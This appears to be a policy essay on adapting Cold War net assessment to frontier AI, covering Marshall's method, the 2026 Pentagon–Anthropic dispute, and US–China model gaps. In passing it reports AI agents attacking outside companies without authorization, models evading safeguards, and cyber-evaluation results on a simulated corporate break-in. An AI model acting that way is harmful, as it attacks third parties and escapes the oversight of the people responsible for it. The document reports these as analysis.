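# Whether net assessment can handle the transition to transformative AI

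## How a net assessment is made

Net assessment is a way of comparing rival states over the long run. An assessor sets one country's forces, budgets, habits and plans beside another's, works out each side's strengths and weaknesses and how they are changing, and gives the result to a policymaker. The US Defense Department developed the method from the early 1970s, with the Soviet Union in mind, mostly in one small Pentagon office, the Office of Net Assessment (ONA). Andrew Marshall, an economist, ran it from 1973 until 2015. CNAS's *Measures of Power* (2019), a posthumous tribute, credits him above all with showing how to plan for long, open-ended conflicts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth closed the office in March 2025 and restored it later that year with a smaller budget.

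Whether net assessment can help a government think about advanced AI depends on what one expects of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, so someone who asks only for competence at most desk jobs may announce AGI years before someone who wants a system to outdo the best professional in every field. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, and means AI that changes the economy and the distribution of power as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever people call it. Misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A misaligned system could cause this, but people have not lost control of it as long as they can still shut it down.

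### Where the method came from

Marshall joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that then worked mainly for the US Air Force, in January 1949. RAND prided itself on systems analysis, which meant calculating which equipment would do a given mission best for the money. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015), a biography of Marshall up to 1973, describes the first big attempt, a study of an air campaign against the Soviet Union that went through at least 400,000 combinations of bomber and weapon and still reached spurious conclusions. Marshall did this kind of work himself, on nuclear targeting, and came to suspect that numbers could not settle the higher choices in strategy. In 1966 he told a convention of political scientists that adding up forces was a way of evading the problem of military power, because a total did not show how one country's forces would cope with another's.

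Marshall turned to the study of organizations. Soviet weapons programs made more sense as the work of services that each had a budget to protect than as a single Moscow planner's best replies to American moves. According to Schutte, Marshall's working propositions were that branches of the Soviet military fought to keep their shares of the budget and mostly succeeded, and that Soviet secrecy made the outcome even more bureaucratic than in the West. Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus applied the same reasoning to air defense. They thought the Soviets spent heavily on it because of the memory of the German invasion. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) recounts their diagnosis and adds that Soviet air defense was a separate service with a preeminent place in the military.

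Marshall's paper *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets* put these ideas into a framework. RAND issued it to the Air Force in April 1972, and it stayed secret until March 2010, according to the opening pages of a German translation, RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972). Marshall argued that the United States was in an arms competition that would go on indefinitely, and that it should work out the nature of that competition, settle its own goals and become good at competing. Arms-control thinking at the time concentrated on keeping the competition stable, while Marshall wanted to know how well the United States was doing in it. CIA figures suggested that the Soviets had raised their military budget without raising the share of their spending that went to defense, and he feared that inefficiency was making the competition too expensive for the Americans. His list of needed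 research included better methods for making net assessments.

By then Marshall was already making net assessments for the White House. In 1970 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, set up a small defense panel, and Marshall wrote a comparison of American and Soviet forces for it. He later considered this his first "national" net assessment. It was largely about gaps in knowledge. Data were missing on Soviet logistics and unit readiness, and nobody had a proper method for judging how the two forces would do against each other in a particular contingency.

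In November 1971 Nixon ordered a reform of the intelligence agencies. Marshall had drafted the order, and somebody added a paragraph without his knowledge that created a net assessment group on the National Security Council staff. Marshall became its head. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who wanted the work done in his own department, set up a rival post of director of net assessment in the Pentagon but left it empty. Very little happened for more than a year. In a memo of 7 March 1973, now filed with Kissinger (1973), *Program for National Net Assessment*, Marshall gave Kissinger five options, including abandoning the whole effort. He recommended starting with one modest study that the Pentagon would accept. Another option was to have an interdepartmental group define the method first. Marshall dismissed this as unlikely to produce much of value and useful mainly as a "ploy" for getting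 the departments involved, but Kissinger ordered it three weeks later.

The ploy worked. The group reported in May, and only Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that civilians had no business assessing military matters. In June the president approved the program, and Kissinger issued the order as *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*. James Schlesinger, an old friend of Marshall's from RAND, became defense secretary that summer and persuaded him to move to the Pentagon, where Marshall took up Laird's empty post on 18 October 1973. A decision in November gave the defense secretary the power to commission assessments.

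During these years Marshall also wrote the two short memos that still define the method, *National Net Assessment* and *The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments*. Their dates are uncertain. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek 2010) dates both to 10 April 1973, while Schutte dates the text of the first to April 1972. *The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments* describes a careful comparison that covers doctrine, training, logistics, design habits and procurement as well as weapons. *National Net Assessment* reduces the task to a few questions a president might ask: whether the country has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse and what is causing it. Marshall admitted that methods hardly existed and that the first attempts would be crude, and he wrote that the best resource available was "sustained hard intellectual effort."

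### The steps, followed on the balance in Europe

ONA never had much of a manual. Skypek found no textbooks on net assessment and concluded that people learned it by apprenticeship, and Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, calls it a practice that one gets better at by doing. Still, Skypek's outline, Bracken's advice and Marshall's memos agree well enough that one can lay out the steps in order. The military balance in Central Europe between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, is a good example to work through, because during the Cold War ONA put more effort into it than into almost anything except the nuclear balance.

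The assessor begins by choosing a competition, which may be a region, such as Central Europe, or a domain, such as war at sea. The choice is easy to get wrong. Bracken's example is General Motors, which in the 1970s watched Ford and Chrysler closely and overlooked Toyota and Nissan. He also advises picking important questions that nobody is working on. He heard Herman Kahn, a strategist and former RAND physicist, tell Pentagon officials that his institute had the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When one of them objected, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on it for a couple of days, which was more than the whole department had done. People had worked on Central Europe, but they had neglected the way they measured the competition there.

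The next step is to define the balance by deciding what to compare, over what period and in what sort of war. Counting divisions and tanks was the natural start in Europe, but it put the Warsaw Pact well ahead without accounting for differences between the units. A Soviet division had fewer men than an American one, and many Soviet divisions needed reservists before they could fight. Counting also could not establish whether Polish or East German troops would fight willingly in a Soviet offensive, or how soon American reinforcements would arrive. Marshall's favorite warning was the German attack of 1940, in which Germany had fewer men and tanks overall but beat the French and British in a few weeks through better doctrine. Eliot Cohen, who worked for Marshall in the 1980s, later criticized Barry Posen, John Mearsheimer and other scholars for how they had assessed the European balance. Skypek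 cites the dispute as a warning against relying too heavily on the size and placement of forces.

The next step is to gather data on both sides, which the Pentagon calls "Red" (the rival) and "Blue" (one's own). For Europe, the gaps were in Soviet logistics and readiness, as Marshall had reported in 1970. They were serious because a division's strength in battle depends on both. Sometimes the facts are known but do not reach the analyst. According to Bracken, a handful of intelligence officers in the 1950s knew that Soviet bomber engines tended to fail on the way across the Arctic, but secrecy rules kept them from telling anyone. RAND's analysts had no reason to think that anything was missing, and they overestimated the bomber threat. Blue data can be nearly as hard to get. Cohen pointed out that the armed services do not like giving a civilian office material that makes them look weak,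 and Stephen Rosen, another veteran of the office, found much of the Defense Department's data imprecise or out of date. These problems weakened early assessments. In a Department of Defense (1974) memo, one reader of a naval assessment agreed with its message but called its measures "still rather crude" and expected that anyone with a moderate grasp of the subject could partly discredit them.

After gathering the data, the assessor tries to work out how the rival measures the balance. This step is the least intuitive and perhaps the most valuable. Marshall argued that Soviet planners probably assumed different scenarios, set different objectives and used different measures of effectiveness, so their judgment of the same forces could differ a good deal from Washington's. Deterrence in Europe depended on the Soviet judgment. If the general staff in Moscow thought little of an expensive NATO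 program, the program did little to deter it, however well it scored in an American study. Analysts use the term "mirror-imaging" for the mistake of assuming that a rival reasons as they do. Reputations also mislead, because they change more slowly than the forces behind them. Bracken quotes the journalist John Gunther, who interviewed leaders in half a dozen countries and called Britain the strongest military power in Asia in October 1941, months before Japan showed that it was not.

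Next, assessors look for trends and for asymmetries, which are differences in goals, resources, organization or doctrine that one side can exploit or suffer from. Trends have to be studied over a long period. Bracken notes that China's missile force opposite Taiwan hardly changed from one year to the next, yet grew from almost nothing to more than 800 missiles in twenty years. Marshall's worry about Europe in 1973 was that the Soviets had caught up in key areas, which made the old American policy of relying on greater wealth and a comfortable technical lead obsolete. Assessors then project the trends twenty or twenty-five years ahead in scenarios, which they often play as war games. They keep the arithmetic simple on purpose. Bracken advises them to "model simple and think complex," since a large computer model tends to hide the guesses built into it about how the variables affect one another.

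Analysts must then reduce all this to a few problems and opportunities. For Europe, a useful finding might have been that Soviet supply lines were weaker than the number of Soviet tanks implied. A defense secretary could use that diagnosis to see where to look, but would still have to decide what to buy. Marshall insisted that assessments stop at the diagnosis. An office that recommends a program becomes a party to the fight over it, and the services would have had even less reason to hand over their data.

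The last step is delivery to one senior reader, the secretary of defense. Having a single reader made candor possible, but it also made the office's influence depend on who was secretary. Marshall directed the office under both Harold Brown and Brown's successor, Caspar Weinberger, but Barry Watts, who worked for Marshall, thought that the assessments mattered most under Brown in the late 1970s, when they shaped a change in nuclear targeting policy, and least under Weinberger.

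### Estimates, systems analysis, war games and forecasts

People often confuse net assessment with related kinds of analysis, the closest of which is the intelligence estimate. An estimate describes the rival, and American intelligence agencies leave US forces out of theirs. Marshall told Kissinger in May 1973 that net assessments would differ by including US forces, programs and policies. According to Bracken, the word "net" comes from this comparison of the two sides, by analogy with net profit. It took years to settle who should do what, and in 1977 the official in charge of estimates on strategic weapons was still circulating a CIA memo titled *What Role Should Intelligence Play in US-Soviet Net Assessments?*

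In systems analysis the job is fixed, say destroying a given list of targets, and the analyst looks for the cheapest way to do it. That works well when someone has already stated the problem clearly, but most problems that reached ONA had not been clearly stated. Marshall also objected, in August 1973 to Schlesinger, that the techniques dated from the 1950s, when the United States was much richer than its opponent and could afford to hedge against the worst case, and that they dealt with largely fictional opponents. When analysts did not know how the Soviets would fight, they assumed that the Soviets would fight as Americans would, or perfectly. Marshall thought that in a long competition the other side would respond to the purchase of another aircraft, so an analyst needed to know more than its price.

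One of the assessor's tools is the war game, in which a Red team typically plays against a Blue team while a Control team referees. The players' reactions can show an analyst that he has misunderstood how one side sees the other. But a game is only one run with a particular set of players, so an analyst can learn little about the balance from its result without other data and trends.

Net assessment is harder to distinguish from forecasting, because assessors also look ahead. A forecaster gives an event a date or a probability, which can later be checked against what happened. An assessor asks where present trends lead if nobody intervenes, and describes several futures without predicting which will occur. Bracken defends this by arguing that governments fail more often because they have no estimate than because they have a wrong one. That is a fair point, but an assessment that commits to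 no outcome is hard to prove right or wrong. Watts called Marshall's influence subtle, indirect and "hard to nail down." Much of the published case for the method also comes from people close to it. Bracken worked with its practitioners for years, and both Skypek and Schutte drew on conversations with Marshall. Many of the assessments remain classified, so outsiders can test only some of the claims made for them.

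### Assumptions behind the method

The method rests on some assumptions that its users seldom had to spell out, because the Soviet Union satisfied nearly all of them.

Net assessment generally assumes that the competitors are states. Skypek defines it as a framework for the long political and military competitions in which states engage, and nearly every item on Marshall's list, from doctrine to procurement, applies to a government with an army. Bracken thinks the same habits of mind would also help someone facing a terrorist cell or negotiating with a contractor, and at least one scholar, Yee-Kuang Heng, has tried to rework the method for the war on terror. These are proposals, though, and ONA's record is about states.

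The rivals must also be few, and the assessor must know who they are. A net result is possible when there are two sides to compare. Skypek's outline includes third parties, but only as influences on a contest between two others, as an ally might tip the balance in Europe. With five or six independent players, each measuring itself against all the others, it is no longer obvious how to calculate a net result.

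Marshall's approach to the Soviets also depended on their changing slowly. An analyst could spend years studying their steady budget shares, their politically protected design bureaus and a military shaped by the invasion of 1941, and find them all still in place when he finished. The 1970 panel paper recommended a follow-up study of twelve to eighteen months, and scenarios covered two decades or more. If a rival changes faster than the assessor can work, even an accurate assessment will be out of date by the time it is finished.

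Net assessment assumes that the assessor can see his own side, which looks like its safest assumption. Even in the Pentagon this was only partly true, because the services were reluctant to cooperate and the records were poor. But the forces Marshall wanted to measure belonged to the government that employed him, and he reported to the secretary of defense, who was in charge of them.

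## Counting AI that private companies build and own

Lockheed built the US Navy's Polaris missiles, but the Navy owned them after delivery. The Pentagon knew how many it had and how they had performed in tests, and a president did not need Lockheed's consent to use one. The Soviet state also owned its missiles. ONA could therefore list what each side owned or commanded and treat the list as a fair guide to what each could bring to a war.

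No government owns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, in this way. A few companies train the models, keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it) and sell access to customers around the world. The Pentagon is not a very large customer. Its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

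An assessor has to ask four separate questions about privately owned AI, which state ownership settled all at once for missiles. What exists, including models a company has not released? What does the state know about it? What may the state use, and on what terms? What could the state take over if the company refused, and how long would that take? The answers can differ greatly for the same model, as the Pentagon and Anthropic found in 2026.

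### What the Pentagon may use

The Pentagon and Anthropic agree on most of the facts of their dispute, and the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists them. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than commercial customers had. Those rules still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining limits but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

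On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to accept his terms. If they refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The court noted that he was treating the company as a danger to national security in one threat and as essential in the other.

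Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the label that day and also forbade defense contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memo justifying the label and warned in it that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Two days after the date on the memo, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close."

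The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Once Claude Gov is on a government system, it does not change, and Anthropic cannot alter it, turn it off or see what users ask it. Nor can the company enforce its two limits, which exist only in the contract. In this respect a delivered model is much like a delivered missile, but the Pentagon cannot count on getting the next model. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary on the annual defense act, that companies release new frontier models many times a year, so an agency that keeps its old model but gets no replacement soon falls behind.

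Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The California court ruled for the company on 27 August. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing its policy, and that the company did not fit the first law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to sabotage by an "adversary." The second law covers "any person," as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under that law by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse a task during a war. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, and that the dissenting judge argued that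 the law required malicious intent.

That evidence is fairly weak. The California court described a similar episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The appeals court's worry about unpredictability is harder to dismiss. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one judge at the hearing in May called Claude a "fundamental black box." But this worry applies to every developer, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other such models.

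Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while the California injunction blocks the wider ban. The ruling could also affect companies outside AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, asks whether a logistics firm that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection is now a supply-chain risk.

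The Pentagon still had frontier AI. In May it agreed with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their models on its classified networks for any lawful operational use. How much it lost by excluding Anthropic depends on how much better Claude was at military work than these substitutes. Other parts of the government did not treat Anthropic as dangerous. According to news reports in the California case, the National Security Agency was deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, in April. Because access to Anthropic's models differed across the government that spring, an assessor could not have accurately written that "the United States" had or lacked it.

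Trump tried to settle the matter for all suppliers on 5 June with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It forbids companies to disable, degrade or modify a system that the military depends on without the government's approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. It also orders agencies to end agreements with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. This clause is widely seen as a response to the Anthropic case, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum strengthens the government's hold on the models it already has, but it may narrow the choice of future models, because the government must drop a company that insists on limits even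 if its models are the best. The order to bring in models from several suppliers reduces that risk, provided the other suppliers keep up.

### What the state can stop and what it could seize

The government has shown that it can stop a company from offering a model much more easily than it can make the company hand one over. Anthropic's model Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and in April the company gave it only to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems. In June it released Fable 5, a version with safeguards against finding such flaws, to the public. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to obtain a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

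The administration's reasons are disputed. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported for the news site Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. His source was one unnamed person, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their talks about the controls. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amodei had refused to fix it. Lutnick's letter mentioned possible use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Lutnick restored Mythos access for certain "trusted partners" on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June.

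The legal basis was doubtful. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and three of its advisory opinions held that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer sued, but the order took effect long before any court could rule on it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the letter (S&P Global, 2026). He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

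An assessor who had read only the letter would have expected foreigners to lose access. Predicting that American companies would lose it too would have required knowing how Anthropic identified its customers, and Cold War balances did not include that kind of fact.

No court has said whether the Defense Production Act can force a company to supply a model without its usual limits, because Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the act. Outright seizure has a discouraging precedent. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. If the government won in court, it could copy the weights and occupy the data centers, but it would still need the researchers to build the next model, and they could resign.

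### What the state knows

Officials depend heavily on the companies to know what exists. Kessler said that the government assesses frontier models independently, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department. But early access is voluntary under the June executive order, which lets developers show officials a model up to 30 days before release. A person close to the White House told Albergotti that the warning about Fable 5's safeguards came from Amazon.

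The White House Accord of 29 September is also voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the accord was announced. NDTV Profit (September 2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, and that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label. The auditors may learn a good deal about the models, but nobody can enforce the accord, so an assessor cannot rely on seeing the auditors' findings.

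An October 2026 Senate bill by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would make some reporting compulsory for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to the weights, and any cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without a prompt. This is a reasonable demand, since AI agents attacked outside companies without authorization that summer. The companies would also have to certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate, and report thefts of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours of discovery.

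This would be a real but incomplete improvement for an assessor. The list deals more with security than with how capable a company's next model will be. Because the duty depends on a contract, a developer that does little or no business with the Pentagon could escape it, however good its models are. The government might then have the least information about American companies it is on bad terms with.

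### How far China can direct its companies

Chinese officials have more ways to make a company obey. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization to support state intelligence work, and large private companies have Communist Party committees. Regulators also have little to fear from the courts. In November 2020 they stopped the stock listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after Ma criticized them in a speech. A Chinese developer that objected to the army's terms could not expect a judge to take its side.

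A company that obeys the state may still fail to deliver what officials want. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, to train its next model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's. The training failed, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and postponed the model. Coercion also frightens investors. Chinese technology companies lost much of their market value in the campaign that followed the Ant affair, and in February 2025 Xi Jinping invited leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, to a meeting meant to restore their confidence.

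Beijing also cannot be sure that what its companies tell it is true. Wuhan Hongxin, a chip venture backed by local government, closed in 2021 without bringing a chip to market. Marshall learned to see Soviet weapons programs as the work of organizations with budgets to protect, and analysts should see Chinese companies that compete for subsidies and official favor the same way. Still, Beijing can probably use a larger share of what its companies have than Washington can, so a lead in American models does not necessarily put Washington ahead of Beijing.

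### National assets or separate actors

One way to deal with this is to treat the companies as national assets and count their models as part of American strength. The best argument for doing so is the Second World War. In 1939 the US Army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers, and an assessor who counted only the army would have missed the carmakers' factories. In February 1942 the government stopped the production of civilian cars, and the carmakers turned to tanks, trucks and aircraft. But this took a national emergency, generous contracts and time. Ford began building its bomber plant at Willow Run in 1941 and did not reach a rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944, and AI changes a lot in three years.

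The history of semiconductors is closer to the present case. In the early 1960s the military and the space program bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American companies made, so they could largely decide what those companies developed. By the 1980s they were minor customers in a huge commercial market. In 1987 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips. The Pentagon responded by helping to pay for Sematech, a research consortium of American chip makers. Commercial chips had greatly strengthened the United States, but the Pentagon now had to bargain with an industry it had once dominated. Frontier AI developers have never depended on military orders the way early chip makers did.

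The other position is that the companies are separate actors. One of the best arguments for it comes from the administration's own supporters. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a vendor able to withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if it intends no sabotage. The institute concludes that officials should decide how to fight wars, which Amodei had also said in public. But the risk it describes would not exist if companies always wanted what the state wanted. Anthropic has foreign customers, public shareholders and convictions about how people should use its models, and any of these can bring it into conflict with the Pentagon.

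The companies are not independent powers, even if an assessor calls them separate. They operate under American law, and one letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take Anthropic's best models off the market. An assessor who gave every large developer its own column would also be unable to say who was ahead of whom.

The separate-actor view is the better starting point because, under it, the assessor has to show that the state can use a model before counting it, though the view is easy to overstate. How much to count depends on the scenario. In a peacetime contract dispute, the government has the models already on its servers and whatever other suppliers will sell it. In a long war against a major power, it could probably draw on nearly everything the companies have, though not immediately.

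### Recording access and control

An assessment can keep the usual comparison of capability and attach a short record to each important model. The record would cover how capable the model is and who tested it, since a developer's own results deserve less weight than a government laboratory's. It would list the agencies that hold the model, the uses their contracts exclude, and the date their access ends. It would also include estimates of how long the state would need to stop the company from offering the model, to switch to another supplier's model, or to force the company to deliver its own.

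The events of 2026 provide some first estimates of how long government action takes. Stopping Anthropic took a day, and the administration allowed six months to replace Claude in the Pentagon's systems. Nobody knows how long it would take to compel a company, or whether the courts would allow it.

Between 26 February and 4 March 2026, the Pentagon went from negotiating a wider deployment of Claude to giving itself six months to remove it. Claude was equally capable on both dates, so a balance that recorded only capability, without the extra entries, would have shown no change.

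The record also needs an entry for the rival's access. Unlike a missile, a model can serve both sides at once if one of them buys access through a front company, steals the weights or trains a copy on the model's answers. If the suspicion that Albergotti reported was correct, Mythos should have been counted on both sides for a time, and perhaps on China's before some American agencies had it.

Many entries for Chinese companies would be blank, as would some for companies in San Francisco. Marshall's 1970 panel paper consisted largely of gaps like these. The American gaps are easier to close because Congress can require the companies to report.

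## Comparing the United States and China by their differences

American developers produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese developers 30, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, which takes the figures from Stanford University's yearly AI Index. Marshall would probably have learned as little from this count as from a count of divisions in Central Europe, and would have looked for asymmetries instead. The United States and China differ in what they have plenty of, what they lack, and perhaps what they want from AI.

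### How far behind the best Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one score for each model, so the gap between American and Chinese models can be measured in months. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached about that score at the end of March, so DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind. Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14.

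Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reaches a very different conclusion, that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely." The figure that news reports quote most comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and choose the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points there and China's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a lead of 2.7 percent. That percentage depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the lead would shrink to 1.6 percent without any change in the models. It is more useful to convert the 39-point lead into a preference rate. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. That is a small lead on everyday questions, many of which both models can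 answer well, and it is weak evidence about harder work.

Developers' own results can also make the gap look small. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 on 12. But Moonshot chose which results to publish. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which chooses its own tests, put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

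Hacking ability matters more to a defense department than chat ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the gap in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as American models released four months earlier, and on a long simulated attack it matched one released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged by six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed.

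But American models had made one of their largest jumps in April. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on the same simulated attack, a 32-step break-in to a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models used about 20 of them to take full control of the target, and K3 did so with none.

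Measuring the lag in months is also less exact than it looks. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on its index. It also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months. The two estimates probably differ because new models arrive in jumps. If progress speeds up, the gap in capability will also grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks the lag itself could grow to nine months.

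China's position close behind the United States also depends partly on having a leader to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream. They train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and adopt methods that American developers have already paid to test. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. The second figure is a rough guess about a hypothetical case, but if it is anywhere near right, China is much better placed to keep up than to take the lead.

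### Chips, power, money and use

Many of the people who publish figures on the other differences have a stake in them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) compares Chinese and American chip output, and Anthropic benefits if Washington keeps American chips from its Chinese competitors. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimates each country's computing power as part of a case that America has room to slow down. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a January 2025 memo from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, argues for large government programs. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave a House committee a broader set of figures in April. MeriTalk and The Next Web (2026) report Stanford's findings on talent and public use of AI, and The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, interviewed former officials and security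 executives about military use.

| Area | United States | China | What the measure misses | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best models | Every frontier model since 2023, by Epoch AI's index | Seven months behind on average | Reliability in real work; unreleased models | Roughly steady, may widen |
| Hacking | Step 28.5 of 32 in the simulated attack | Step 17 | Real networks have defenders | Lag narrowed up to June 2026, unclear since |
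| Compute | About 16 times China's, by 80,000 Hours' estimate | Huawei's 2026 output is 4 percent of Nvidia's, according to Anthropic | Other chipmakers; rented and smuggled chips | US lead growing |
| Electricity | 4,439 terawatt-hours generated in 2022 | 8,950 terawatt-hours in 2022; 540 gigawatts of capacity added in 2025 | Whether there are chips to use the power | China's lead growing |
| Talent | Less able than before to attract foreign researchers | More than half of the top researchers took their first degree there | How much compute each researcher gets | Toward China |
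| Spending | $650 billion planned by four companies for 2026 | $53 billion planned by Alibaba over three years | Chinese state money; lower costs | US lead probably growing |
| Adoption in the economy | 28.3 percent, 24th in the world | ByteDance's chatbot has 380 million users a month | Whether firms produce more | Unclear |
| Armed forces | Frontier models on classified networks | DeepSeek models for drone swarms, hacking and hospitals | Whether units could rely on them in combat | Both adopting; no comparable figures |

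Compute and electricity have to be considered together, because a data center needs both and each country is short of what the other has. American developers have the chips but warn that they will run out of power. Chan cites a forecast that data centers will use about 9 percent of American electricity by 2030. China builds power plants far faster, though about 80 percent of its new capacity is solar and wind, which produce power only part of the time. It also lacks enough good chips to turn the extra power into frontier models.

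China's lead in electricity therefore helps it little at the frontier today, but it could help a great deal if Chinese factories learned to make advanced chips in large numbers. Chan reports that the factories aim to go from 20,000 advanced wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. Anthropic is more skeptical and expects Huawei's output to drop to 2 percent of Nvidia's in 2027. An assessor should follow those two forecasts more closely than the next benchmark.

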